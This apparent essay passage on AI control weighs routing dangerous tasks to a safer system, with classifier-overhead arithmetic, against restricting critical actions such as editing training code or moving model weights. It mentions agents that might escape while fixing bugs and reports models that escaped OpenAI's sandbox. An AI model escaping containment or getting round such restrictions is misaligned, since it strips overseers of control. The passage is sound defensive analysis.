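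The calculation assumes that the developer knows in advance which tasks are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of its million tasks are dangerous, and its classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The classifier sends 900 dangerous tasks and 9,990 harmless ones to the safer system. The overhead is now 108 percent, and the ordinary system still does 100 of the dangerous tasks. To keep the overhead at 20 percent with the same detection rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 900.

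Some dangers also don't come from the task. An agent could try to escape while fixing a trivial bug, if it has access to the right systems. A developer that reserves its safest system for the tasks it considers dangerous can also underestimate its models, as OpenAI did in the July test.

Controlling access would reduce the need to guess. Companies already let only a few employees make payments from the corporate bank account, and everyone else must send a request. A developer could allow only the safer system to change training code, grant permissions or move model weights. Ordinary agents would ask it to act for them, so the developer would need to list a few dangerous actions rather than judge every task. An agent that found a way around the restriction would still be dangerous, as the models that escaped OpenAI's sandbox were.

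Concentrating the cost of safety on a few critical tasks works better when the cost comes from running a system than when it comes from training one. If a readable model needs ten times the compute to train, the developer pays for all that training even if it uses the model for only one task in 1,000. It could train a smaller readable model instead, but that model might not be able to do the most dangerous tasks, such as designing the next generation of AI, because many of them are also the hardest. Extra checks on an ordinary model avoid this problem because the developer pays for them only when it uses them. For example, it could have dozens of separate AI reviewers examine each critical action.
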